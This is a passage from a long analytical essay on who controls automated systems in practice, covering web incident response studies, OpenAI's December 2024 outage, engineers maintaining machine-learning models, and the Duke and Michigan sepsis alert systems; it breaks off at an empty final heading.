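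The decisions rested mainly on agreement among peers. Eight engineers considered five explanations and turned part of the home page off and on again in the busiest season of the year, and the published timeline does not mention an executive approving any of it. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction that real authority passes to subordinates when a matter is too urgent for a superior to investigate. But peers can also agree on a wrong explanation, since colleagues who remember the same recent incident may all follow the same mistaken lead.

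Grayson's *Approaching Overload* (2019) follows the explanations more closely. Members of the SNAFUcatchers consortium donated cases, and Grayson chose four in which part of a system had become overloaded. From the chat logs, Grayson charted every explanation the engineers shared, the signals that prompted it, and whether they acted on it. The engineers' mental models had gaps, which they filled during the incident. Finding the cause was hard partly because a fault often showed its effects far from its source, and the alarms mostly reported that a single measurement had crossed a threshold.

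Grayson also compared how people and automatic safeguards dealt with overload. Both can drop some work, do it less thoroughly, bring in more resources, or postpone it to a quieter time. The automation mostly used the quicker, more local measures, while the engineers used all four and compensated where the automation fell short. These cases predate the AI agents that some companies now use for operations work.

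### The cost of bringing in help

At Etsy, one invitation was enough to bring in the blog engineer. In a larger incident, someone has to work out which skills are missing, find a person who has them, wait for a reply, arrange access and explain what has already been tried. The person best able to explain is usually the one closest to fixing the problem. The SNAFUcatchers report describes this as a dilemma because newcomers may speed up the diagnosis, but briefing them takes attention away from it.

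Laura Maguire studied the mental effort of coordinating incident response in her doctoral research. Maguire's *The Secret Lives of SREs* reports that she examined 62 incidents in four organisations over three years. She also spent two summers at IBM, with full access to the teams that kept its key services running. *Controlling the cognitive costs of coordination during incident response* lists her methods there as observation, interviews, case analysis and debriefings after incidents.

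Her main criticism is of the incident commander, a role many companies have borrowed from the emergency services, in which one person directs the others and makes the decisions. She accepts that this can work in slow or familiar incidents. In a fast and unfamiliar one, the commander has to follow the technical detail while managing a growing crowd, and everyone else may have to wait.

Engineers respond by talking in small private groups, where they can think without interruption. Managers who review the incident afterwards often see this as a breach of discipline and try to prevent it. Maguire considers it a sensible way to cope, although it leaves the other participants uninformed. These private conversations also make it harder to establish who controlled a system, because the official channel may show the commander announcing a rollback that two engineers had agreed on elsewhere ten minutes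 earlier.

Responders who ask for help may also be asking for permission. In slides for a conference talk, Allspaw (2021) lists what authority the group has and what authority it needs among the questions responders face. So Allspaw, who emphasises the skill of engineers, does not assume that they are allowed to do everything they can do.

### OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024

AI companies' models run on the same kinds of infrastructure as other large internet services and can become unavailable for the same reasons. On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, were badly degraded or unavailable for more than four hours. The fault was in the infrastructure, not the models. Maintaining the models raises separate problems.

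OpenAI's postmortem, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), traces the outage to a new monitoring service. OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, groups of computers that it manages with a system called Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which runs the models and other programs that serve users, and a control plane, which engineers and other software use to administer the cluster. OpenAI wanted more detailed measurements of its control planes as part of an effort to make its services more reliable.

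Engineers tried the monitoring service on a test cluster on 10 December and saw no problems. They also checked how much processing power and memory it would need on the live clusters, but not how many requests it would send to the control planes. The service made every computer in a cluster carry out operations that took more work as the cluster grew. On the simplest reading, if each of *n* computers makes a request that takes work proportional to *n*, the total load is proportional to *n*². A cluster ten times as large as the test cluster would then have a hundred times the load, which would explain why the test looked fine.

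A second effect, the temporary storage of network addresses, hid the damage. Programs in a cluster find one another through DNS, a directory of addresses that depended on the control plane. Each computer kept a temporary copy of the addresses it had used, so programs could still reach one another for a while after the control plane failed. The change continued to spread during the roughly twenty minutes it took for the copies to expire.

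| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.23 pm | Engineers approve the change and the automated release begins |
| 2.51–3.20 pm | The change reaches all clusters |
| 3.13 pm | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3.16 pm | Engineers identify the cause; customers begin to notice problems |
| 3.27 pm | Engineers start moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3.40 pm | The effect on customers is at its worst |
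| 4.36 pm | The first cluster recovers |
| 7.38 pm | All clusters have recovered |

The engineers had a warning before customers noticed anything, and three minutes later they knew the cause. They needed to remove the monitoring service, but the command had to go through the control plane, which was too overloaded to accept it. OpenAI calls this "the locked out effect". According to the company's timeline, the change was still reaching clusters four minutes after engineers had identified it as the cause, and the first cluster recovered 76 minutes after that.

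The engineers tried three ways to regain access at once. They made clusters smaller, which reduced the load on the control planes. They blocked network access to the administrative interface so that the control planes could catch up without receiving new resource-intensive requests. They also added servers to handle the requests already waiting. Together, these measures restored enough access for the engineers to remove the monitoring service, first from some clusters and then from others. Recovery was still uneven because many programs restarted at the same time and their downloads overloaded the clusters again, and engineers had to intervene manually.

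In terms of the four abilities, the engineers noticed the problem early, and nothing in the postmortem suggests that they lacked permission to fix it, but for more than an hour they lacked the technical means. An order from a regulator or the chief executive at 3.20 pm would not have helped, because carrying it out would have required the same command. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) points out that the engineers had checked the new service's resource use before releasing it. The problem came from how the service interacted with the control plane, which a review of the service alone could easily miss.

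OpenAI acknowledged that it had no guaranteed way to access an overloaded control plane and promised to build one. Engineers call this kind of emergency access a break-glass mechanism, after the glass over a fire alarm. The company also promised to release changes more gradually and to make the data plane less dependent on the control plane, so that users would still get answers when the control plane failed.

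That last change would help in an outage like this one. But if a model were giving dangerous answers while the control plane was down, a more independent data plane would let it continue, and engineers would have fewer ways to intervene. The emergency route therefore matters more as the service becomes more robust. The postmortem contains only a promise to build that route, so it is not evidence that the route exists or has worked under load.

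### Small samples and sympathetic researchers

The studies of internet operations agree with one another, but they are not independent. Woods's laboratory at Ohio State led the STELLA workshop, and Grayson and Maguire did their research at the same university. Their work shares the line of representation and much of its vocabulary. Allspaw's slides *Lessons From Web Operations* list him as Etsy's chief technology officer at the time of his thesis. He was therefore studying his own company's staff, who may have been reluctant to criticise management in front of him. Etsy also sponsored the STELLA workshop. Orr, too, worked for the company he studied and had trained alongside its technicians.

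Allspaw studied only one outage, the workshop covered three incidents, and Grayson studied four. Maguire's 62 incidents are a much better basis for describing patterns, but they come from four organisations that were willing to let a researcher in, and a company with frightened engineers and a chaotic rota would be less likely to volunteer.

According to the SNAFUcatchers report, the companies at the workshop presented incidents in which engineers had prevented a wider failure. These cases are useful for learning what skilled engineers do, but they cannot show how often skill is enough, because the workshop did not include incidents in which it failed.

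Chat logs are a biased record because they rarely capture conversations held in person. If a vice-president walked over to an engineer's desk and told her to keep the checkout page running at any cost, the log would show only what she did next. Grayson had chat logs but not the computers' own records, and acknowledges that this limited the analysis of what the machines were doing.

Public incident reports provide little information about the difficult choices engineers make. Maguire and at least one colleague (2024) searched more than 10,000 reports from nearly 600 organisations for signs of such choices. The words "tradeoff" and "sacrifice" appeared twice each, while "rollback" appeared 60 times and "revert" 70. Writers may describe a hard choice in other words, but the counts suggest that companies report what engineers did more readily than what they gave up.

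These weaknesses affect some conclusions more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that engineers can lose the tools they need for a repair, and OpenAI had no reason to invent an embarrassing one. To support the much broader claim that skilled people are the main reason internet services keep working, researchers would need to compare services with different staff, tools and rates of change, which none of these studies set out to do.

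### What executives control

One could still argue that the engineers are not in charge, because executives decide how many people are on call, how often the software changes and how reliable the service has to be. Those decisions may largely determine what the engineers can do when an alert arrives.

When something breaks, engineers look first at the latest change, a habit that makes sense partly because of their company's policy on how often to release software. In *presentation building software at etsy* (2016), an Etsy programmer describes about 200 colleagues updating the site more than 40 times a day. At that rate there is nearly always a recent change to suspect, and it is usually small enough to undo. A company that released software once a month would have fewer changes to examine, but each would contain far more.

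A reliability target works in a similar way. If a company decides that a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time, the target allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. OpenAI's outage lasted 262 minutes from first impact to full recovery, which would use up six months' allowance. Executives who took the target seriously might then slow down releases or pay for emergency access. Neither OpenAI's postmortem nor the accounts of the three workshop incidents mention such a target, so they cannot show whether targets have this effect.

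Xerox provides the clearest evidence for the sceptic. In the early 1990s a district manager in Denver arranged portable radios for groups of technicians so that they could consult one another on the road. After six months, as Brand recounts, the technicians reported that the radios helped with diagnosis, training and the supply of parts. Headquarters wanted savings it could measure. It concluded that more efficient technicians meant it could employ fewer of them, and it reduced the radios' range to cut costs, which left some colleagues out of reach. The technicians still decided how to repair each machine, but other people decided how many technicians there were and whom they could ask for help. (Within a few years the company did give radios to all 25,000 of its technicians.)

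Executives can also take over during an incident. The SNAFUcatchers report describes plans to move a company's operations to a backup site if it cannot repair a fault in time. This drastic step may be impossible to reverse, and technical staff usually lack the authority to order it. They know it may be coming, however, and the report suggests that they attempt some of their riskier repairs to finish before someone else makes the decision. An executive can thus influence what engineers do without giving an order. Maguire has since given a talk, *Hard Choices, Tight Timelines* (Maguire), on the trade-offs that managers make during incidents.

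The studies of engineers can show little about how much these earlier decisions matter, and the companies' own reviews don't add much. At the workshop, the SNAFUcatchers researchers found that postmortems concentrated on code and the sequence of events and rarely covered staffing, management or the pace of releases. OpenAI's postmortem follows the same pattern. It explains why engineers could not reach the control plane, but not why the company had no emergency route to it, who might have asked for one, or what the company chose to work on instead.

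Comparisons could help answer such questions, and Xerox ran one. In the 1990s its researchers built a shared database of repair tips written by technicians, despite resistance from headquarters. In France they gave it to 40 technicians and compared them with 40 similar technicians without it. After two months, Brand reports, the group with the database had about 10 per cent lower parts costs and 10 per cent shorter service times. The technicians could share their tips with colleagues across the country only because managers in France had agreed to pay for the system.

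## How engineers maintain machine-learning models in use

When part of Etsy's home page broke in December 2014, engineers could see within minutes that a request had become slow. But a machine-learning model can give wrong answers for weeks without slowing anything down, so the engineers who maintain such models spend much of their time working out whether anything is wrong. Many of their repairs change what users receive.

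*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes this work using interviews with 18 engineers, each responsible for a model in live use. The interviews took place in the academic year 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared. The researchers first recruited through their professional contacts, which skewed towards large companies on the US west coast. They then advertised in online communities, looked for people at smaller firms, and continued until further interviews only confirmed the themes they already had. The final sample had six engineers each from small, medium-sized and large companies, in fields including self-driving cars, banking, advertising, retail and cybersecurity. All but two worked in the United States.

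Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and used open questions about how the engineer built, released, monitored and repaired models. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes. The study records what engineers said they did, because the researchers did not observe anyone at work.

### Why so much of the work stayed manual

The researchers had expected to find less work for people. Earlier studies had shown that preparing data and building a model take a lot of trial and error, but running a finished model looked easier to automate. In the textbook procedure, an engineer tests the model on data held back from training. If it passes, she can schedule a program to keep retraining it on fresh data.

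Programs automatically collected data and retrained models on schedules that ranged from hourly to every few months. The engineers read the results at each stage of a release and decided themselves whether a new version should go to more users. They also took turns on call and added to the test data as new failures appeared.

This work continued partly because customers, products and data kept changing, so old tests missed new failures. Faults also seldom recurred. One engineer had forgotten to strip apostrophes from text, and another found that half the values in one field had been missing for a long time. Nobody could write a check in advance for every such fault. Engineers even set retraining schedules by convenience. One described the choice as "finger to the wind", and another started a new round whenever the last one finished, every three or four hours.

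### How a model fails while every server looks healthy

Suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications, and the team that supplies the income figures switches from yearly to monthly amounts. An applicant who earns £36,000 a year now appears to earn £3,000. The model still returns a score in the usual time and the servers report no errors, but the lender turns down people it would have accepted the day before.

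Ordinary monitoring measures whether a program responds, how fast, and how often it crashes. A model will return a score for almost any input in the right format, so these measures can all look normal while its decisions are wrong. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, call this failing silently. For example, an engineering manager working on self-driving cars told Shankar and colleagues about a change to the training code that had swapped two variables, yet accuracy in training was high. One of the manager's colleagues happened to notice the mistake while reading the code, and the manager couldn't think of another way they would have found it.

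The surest way to check a model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but this information often comes late. An engineer in finance said that it took at least two weeks to arrive and sometimes never came. Some systems also prevent the evidence from existing. Leest and colleagues, who held group discussions with 37 practitioners in six organisations, give the example of content recommendation, where engineers cannot see how users would have responded to something else. Similarly, an applicant whom a lender refuses cannot show that she would have repaid the loan. Teams in six of the seven discussions tracked statistics about their models' predictions, but teams in only four tracked outcomes.

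This is a problem for the overseer described in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A loan officer who looks at a single refusal sees nothing unusual. The malfunction appears only across many decisions, and only if somebody has already defined what counts as a malfunction. Some teams in the Berkeley study set a minimum standard, such as 95 per cent accuracy for a program that classifies images, below which they considered the system broken. Whoever chooses that figure therefore strongly influences when the overseer, who works above the line of representation, will see a malfunction.

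### From the alert to the repair

Trouble usually first shows up as an alert or a complaint. Engineers attach automatic checks to a model's inputs and predictions, for example that an age lies between 18 and 100. With enough checks, false alarms are nearly certain. If each of *m* independent checks gives a false alarm on a given day with probability *p*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. For 200 checks and a probability of 1 per cent, that comes to 87 per cent. (Real checks are seldom independent, so the figure is only an illustration.)

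The engineer on call has to decide which alerts to believe. One engineer who worked on recommendations told Shankar and colleagues that about 90 per cent of alerts needed no immediate action. At an advertising company, new staff panicked during their first two turns on call, so the company had them shadow a colleague until they knew the patterns. The same company was building a model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on similar ones. Such a tool would spare engineers many needless alerts, but it would also make it harder for them to notice problems that earlier engineers had habitually ignored.

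If the engineer takes the alert seriously, she has to find out whether the data are faulty or the world has changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, distinguishes two kinds of real change. In data drift, the inputs start to differ from the model's training data, as when a lender starts to attract younger applicants. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, as when people with the same income become less likely to repay.

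A data fault can look just like a real change. The lender's average income figure would fall if a recession began, or if somebody switched from yearly to monthly amounts. Leest and colleagues point out that neither the size of a shift nor its source settles whether anyone needs to intervene. Engineers compare groups of customers to see where the shift is concentrated, ask the teams that supply the data, and consult people who know the business. If they mistake a fault for a real change and retrain on the faulty data, they build the fault into the next model.

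In *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, the first version of the Berkeley study, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) report that engineers retrained their models so often that they worried little about gradual drift. A cybersecurity engineer whose team retrained its model every day said that they could go back to another version if a training run went wrong. Other teams kept a simpler model in reserve. Returning to an older model is quick, but with daily retraining the next run may replace it unless somebody pauses the schedule.

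Engineers often preferred to add a rule that corrected or blocked a model's output rather than change the model itself. One team's model, which picked out names in text, kept missing the Egyptian president because writers spell his name in many ways. Retraining would have meant relabelling all the training data, so the engineer added a rule that recognised similar spellings.

### One chatbot and five possible responses

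An engineer at a financial technology company described a customer-support chatbot built on a language model. If a customer asked when a business was open, the model might suggest "9 am" without knowing the hours. The team added a filter that withheld any suggested reply containing a time. The engineer mentioned only the filter, but the other usual fixes would have affected customers differently.

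| Response | What a customer who asks about opening hours gets |
|---|---|
| Ignore the problem | A confident reply that may be wrong |
| Treat it as missing data and supply the hours | The right time, if the model uses the data |
| Filter out replies that contain a time | No suggested reply, even when it would have been correct |
| Retrain the model | Perhaps a better reply, with possible changes to replies on other subjects |
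| Return to an older model | Whatever the older model suggests, on this and every other subject |

The engineer said that the company released the chatbot slowly, and that when a reply looked odd, someone from the product team sent a message asking whether to create a rule against it. A short exchange between colleagues was apparently enough to change what customers could learn from the chatbot. The engineer did not mention any formal approval, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the researchers did not ask about risk or governance and did not interview product managers.

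Such rules can also last for years, much longer than the travel company's nine-hour rollback. The engineer who worked on recommendations said that removing old filters was too risky even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might have come to depend on them. After years, the person who knew why a filter was added may have left.

### Which repairs amount to control

Calling this maintenance work control may seem a stretch, because the companies in the study set the direction for their engineers. Product managers and other colleagues helped choose the measures of success. At a website-building company, a new model could go to all users only if it led more people to subscribe. At an advertising company, some models needed approval from across the organisation because so much revenue depended on them.

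Much of the work does resemble a mechanic's. An engineer who repairs a broken data feed or restarts a failed training job returns the system to behaviour the company has already accepted. Adding examples to a test set does not by itself change any output. A regulator might ask how long a fault lasted and whom it harmed, but the repair involves no new choice about how to treat people.

Some repairs involve choices about what a system does and for whom. A filter determines which questions go unanswered. Returning to an older model can bring back errors that affected one group of customers, even if average accuracy hardly changes. At a cloud-computing company, a model allocated resources among customers, and staff had written fixed rules to protect the most critical ones. At the start of the Covid pandemic, those rules reserved resources for hospitals. Few people would object to that, but the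 rules determined who got resources first in a shortage, and regulators and lower-priority customers would want to know about such decisions.

Retraining is harder to classify. Engineers do it routinely, perhaps without intending to change any particular decision, but the lender's new model may reject an applicant whom the old one would have accepted. Silencing an alert changes no outputs, but if the alert was genuine, silencing it prolongs the harm.

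A reasonable test is whether an engineer's action makes the system treat people in a way the company had not already approved. How much this matters depends on what the system is for. A rule about spellings of a president's name matters little in a tool that labels news articles, but a similar rule in a program that compares bank customers with a sanctions list could determine whose account the bank freezes.

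### What has changed since the interviews

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 sources, including 39 websites for monitoring tools. In these sources, software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still choose most of the measurements and investigate most of the causes. Finding the cause of a problem is the most common difficulty, reported in 31 sources, and engineers still complain of false alarms. The review counts publications, so it cannot show how many companies work this way, but the division of labour resembles the one the Berkeley engineers described.

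Language models have changed how engineers check a model's output. A lender can eventually compare a prediction with whether the borrower repaid, but a chatbot's reply has no single correct version. Many tools therefore use a second language model to score the first one's replies. Others provide guardrails, which automatically block or mask replies that break a rule. The fintech team wrote its filter after seeing odd replies, but a company that buys guardrails can decide, before any incident, much of what users may receive. The software then enforces those decisions without further human approval.

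Little independent evidence shows how well these tools work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 contain no formal evaluation and only nine test it in live use. For example, the monitoring company Sentry reports that more than 600 Anthropic engineers use its product and that incidents end 20 to 30 per cent faster, but Naveed and colleagues list this among the claims without an evaluation. They also find little evidence on how reliably language models judge one another's replies.

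Automatic detection looks less effective in Microsoft's incident records, although these end in February 2024. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in the company's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. Nearly half of the generative services were still in development or preview, which may explain part of the gap. Faulty code caused 21.5 per cent of the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely, but code changes made up only 7.6 per cent of the fixes. Engineers working to tight deadlines preferred quicker measures such as rollback.

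Better detection would not settle who may act on an alert. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills were the second most common difficulty in the 2026 review, reported in 30 of the 94 sources. Naveed and colleagues recommend that organisations name the person who investigates each alert and the person who can approve a response.

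## Nurses, doctors and committees running sepsis alerts in hospitals

Before Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched an alert system called Sepsis Watch in November 2018, it assigned nurses to investigate each alert and gave doctors the authority to approve a response.

Sepsis is a reaction to an infection in which inflammation spreads through the body and can make organs fail. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but the early signs resemble those of other illnesses, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients have it. At Duke, about one in five admitted patients develops sepsis, and about one in ten of those dies in hospital. Standard care includes blood cultures, a blood test for lactate and antibiotics, all within three hours. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and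 colleagues, 2020) reports that before Duke launched its sepsis tool, only 51 per cent of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department got all three on time.

A prediction alert is meant to give staff more time. Software reads a patient's electronic record, including age, past illnesses, pulse and test results, and estimates the chance of sepsis in the next few hours. If the estimate passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts someone. A lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. The patient benefits only if someone sees the alert, believes it and acts.

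### Sepsis Watch and the people who studied it

Duke's previous warning system sent pop-up messages directly to staff. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that it produced more than 100 messages a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86 per cent of its notifications. The hospital therefore sent the new alerts to its rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the building.

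Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at the Data & Society research institute, began following the project while Duke was still building the tool. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes that early phase. By the time of the 2019 paper, the fieldwork included 27 interviews with clinicians, technologists and administrators and more than 30 hours of observing clinical work. The full study is *Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Elish and Watkins. Outside foundations paid for the research, so it was financially independent, but it was not detached from the project because Elish wrote the 2019 paper with the tool's developers.

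In early 2019, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues at Duke carried out separate interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). Four of the fifteen had helped to design Sepsis Watch, which may have made the responses more favourable.

### One alert from screen to treatment

Suppose a man comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. The model gives him a new risk score every hour, and if it exceeds 60 per cent, his card on the nurse's tablet turns red. A separate check runs every five minutes and turns the card black if he already meets Duke's criteria for sepsis. The nurse, who is elsewhere in the hospital, reads his record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for him. If the doctor agrees that he needs sepsis treatment, the emergency staff provide it and the nurse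 tracks each step on the tablet until it is complete.

| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model | The score stays below the threshold, so nobody gets an alert |
| Reading the card | Rapid response nurse | The nurse is busy with another patient, or waits for more test results |
| Phone call | Nurse and attending physician | The doctor is resuscitating someone and cannot talk for an hour or two |
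| Diagnosis | Attending physician | The doctor rejects the alert, and the nurse has no power to overrule this |
| Treatment | Emergency doctors and nurses | The doctor does not pass the message on, or the antibiotics arrive late |

The doctor had the formal authority. Duke had told the nurses that they could not diagnose or treat sepsis, and one nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that it made little sense to argue when she was looking at a screen and had never seen the patient. But the nurses had considerable control over when the doctor heard about an alert. Some felt uncomfortable calling with little information and waited for more to appear in the record, although the model's predictions were already good in the first hour of a visit. Waiting used up some of the time that the alert was supposed to save.

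Doctors had reasons to be sceptical. On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and the system rated another seven as high risk. At the chosen threshold, only 20 per cent of the high-risk predictions were correct, so perhaps one or two of those seven patients would develop sepsis.

### The repair work

Elish and Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks existing working relationships, and that someone has to mend them before the system can be useful. They call this "repair work" and found that nurses did most of it at Duke. The nurses phoned senior doctors, whom they often did not know, about patients the nurses had not examined. This reversed the usual direction of instructions in a hospital. In Hao's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, an article about the study, one nurse recalls thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?"

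To make the calls easier, nurses avoided the minutes before a shift change, asked doctors whether it was a good time to talk, and discussed several patients in one call. Nurses told Sandhu and colleagues that they grouped patients by area of the department. This is more plausible than Hao's account that they settled on a single call a day, which is hard to reconcile with three-hour treatment targets.

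Nurses also had to explain the scores to doctors, but the model's predictions come without reasons. When a doctor asked why a patient who looked well had a red card, the nurse did not know. Nurses therefore started reading the patient's full record before phoning, a step the designers had not planned, to present a clinical case instead of a number.

Some doctors still found the calls a nuisance. They believed that an emergency department at a large teaching hospital was already good at spotting sepsis. One complained that whenever they ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch called an hour later. Early on, some also worried that they could be sued if they rejected an alert and turned out to be wrong.

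The complaint about blood cultures has some technical basis. The model's inputs include tests and drugs that doctors order when they already suspect an infection, because Sendak and colleagues had found that these made its predictions more accurate. The predictions of such a model can therefore reflect the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of a different product, the Epic Sepsis Model. When researchers gave it only data from before a patient's treatment or tests, it did no better than chance. This does not show that Duke's model has the same weakness, but a high accuracy score does not show whether the software detected the illness before the doctor did.

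### Does staff discretion protect patients?

If four out of five high-risk predictions are wrong, there is a strong case for letting staff ignore them, because automatic treatment would give antibiotics to many patients who did not need them. A nurse who reads the record and a doctor who examines the patient can rule out many of the false alarms.

Some evidence from another sepsis model supports this view. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes a system in which nurses received each alert and decided whether to tell a doctor. They passed on about 55 per cent. The patients whose alerts they passed on were more likely to get antibiotics on time, and deaths fell after the hospital introduced the model. The nurses' screening may have contributed to these results, but they may also have passed on the alerts for the most obviously ill patients, whom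 doctors would have treated quickly anyway.

The objection to discretion is that it makes care uneven. Two patients with identical red alert cards may wait different lengths of time because one nurse phones at once and another waits for a blood test. An auditor who runs the model on old records can measure its accuracy but not these delays.

It also becomes hard to tell why care improved, if it did. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' reminders, more than the app's alerts, had led to better care. One doctor described becoming more vigilant while imagining the Sepsis Watch team looking down from upstairs. Regular phone calls about sepsis might have had some of that effect without any model. Early treatment can also remove the evidence of whether the prediction was right, as with the lender's refused applicants.

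The published evidence on Duke's results is weaker than some accounts suggest. Hao reports a dramatic fall in deaths but relies on anecdotes from managers and clinicians. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* (2025), a review, credits the system with improving compliance with treatment targets, but the percentages it quotes predate the launch.

Duke's weekly reports showed managers how long patients typically stayed on the first list before a nurse moved them, but the reasons for delays were harder to recover. In the first version, nurses could add a comment only when they moved a patient to another list, in at most 80 characters, and they began using a paper form alongside the tablet. The second version allowed comments of up to 200 characters for any patient. Asking staff to record why they delayed or rejected an alert would take some nursing time, but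 it would make their decisions easier to audit while leaving them free to decide.

### Who could change or stop Sepsis Watch

Nurses and doctors made the decisions about individual patients, while a governance committee oversaw the system. The committee included leaders from emergency nursing, emergency medicine, hospital medicine and information technology. It met every month and approved changes to the software and the procedure. For example, nurses at first relayed messages to the bedside through a charge nurse, who managed patient intake. The procedure changed so that rapid response nurses phoned the bedside nurse directly, because the messages needed to reach the people giving the treatment.

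Duke's innovation team kept the software running under the motto "we built it, we own it". A screen in its office showed the app and the model's output. The system was available 99.34 per cent of the time during the six-month pilot, so it was down for about 29 hours.

Duke's one-page fact sheet for clinicians said to stop using the Sepsis Watch model if staff raised concerns about how the hospital was using it, or if its performance deteriorated because the patients or data had changed. The sheet did not specify how many concerns or how large a deterioration would justify stopping. Clinical leaders also discussed switching the system off if care did not improve, and a safety board oversaw the trial. But nurses used Sepsis Watch continuously during the pilot, so Duke's experience does not show how well these arrangements would have worked in an emergency.

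### Michigan turns off its alerts

The University of Michigan's hospital had to make such a decision in April 2020. It used the Epic Sepsis Model from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the chance of sepsis in the next six hours, and Michigan had set the alert threshold at 6.

Then patients with Covid-19 began to arrive. Many had fevers, but a fever was now much weaker evidence of the bacterial infections that usually cause sepsis. This was a case of concept drift, which *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) includes under the broader term dataset shift.

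Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) write in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that nurses reported too many alerts and that the university paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first Covid patient. Finlayson and colleagues write that the hospital's committee for governing clinical AI decided to pause them. Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee, is an author of both papers, so the public account comes largely from the person in charge. Neither paper explains how the nurses' reports reached the committee, whether anyone objected or who changed the setting.

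Wong and colleagues write that the hospital "paused" the alerts, while Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee "decommissioned" the model, though both may be describing the same act. Wong and colleagues analysed scores from Michigan and three other health systems up to 25 April, so the software may have continued to calculate scores after the nurses stopped receiving alerts. Neither paper mentions a replacement or a restart. Staff presumably relied on their ordinary observation of patients, perhaps with simpler rules based on temperature and pulse, but this is a guess.

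Wong and colleagues later checked the nurses' complaint against data from the 24 hospitals and confirmed that staff had more alerts to deal with. They compared the week beginning three weeks before each system's first Covid case with the week beginning three weeks after it. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Part of the rise in the share came from the fall in patient numbers, since 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would already have been 14 per cent. The remaining patients were also sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not test accuracy.

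### The errors that nurses could not see

The nurses could see there were too many alerts, but they had little chance of seeing which patients the model missed. Michigan researchers measured both with records from December 2018 to October 2019, before the pandemic. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at a threshold of 6, the model would flag 18 per cent of patients and still miss two-thirds of those with sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* adds that an alert was right only 12 per cent of the time.

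In 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would raise alerts for 180 patients, including about 22 of the 70 with sepsis, and would miss the other 48. A nurse might complain about the 158 false alarms, but the 48 missed cases produce no alert, so somebody has to search the records to find them. At Duke, one doctor noticed that two patients had gone to intensive care without a call from Sepsis Watch, but two cases are too few to estimate how often a model fails.

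Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic disputed the findings, saying the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would have missed even more patients. The article also mentions an analysis of 11,500 patients that linked Epic's system with a 4 per cent reduction in deaths from sepsis.

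### What the vendor and the hospital each control

Michigan could choose the threshold, decide which staff received the alerts, and turn them off. Epic controlled the model, including its training data and what counted as a case of sepsis. Singh criticised Epic's use of billing records to identify cases, because hospitals bill differently, but Michigan could not correct this in the model. Finlayson and colleagues list retraining and recalibrating the model among the remedies for dataset shift. A hospital that buys a closed product usually has to ask the vendor to do either, so its main options for acting quickly are to adjust the threshold or stop the alerts.

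The hospital's decision also affected only its own patients. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use the model, and each of the others had to make its own decision. Wong and colleagues do not report whether the other three health systems in their study paused their alerts. They place responsibility for assessing and disabling alerts on health systems, much as the EU's AI Act places it on deployers.

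Duke had more control because it had built its own model and could change the scoring, the screen and the procedure without asking a supplier. But the patient data came from Epic's record system, and Duke's team spent six months on weekly calls with the hospital's IT staff and Epic to work out how to connect the model to it. An Epic update that changed the meaning of a field in the record could have disrupted Duke's model too.

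A hospital that buys a sepsis model may not have this kind of control over it. Duke licensed its model to a company in July 2019, and the 2025 review describes a test of it at Summa Health, a community health system, using 205,005 patient visits to four emergency departments. A hospital that bought the model would get Duke's design, but not the team with the large screen or the doctors and nurses who had spent two years helping to build it.

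### Which hospitals could do the same?

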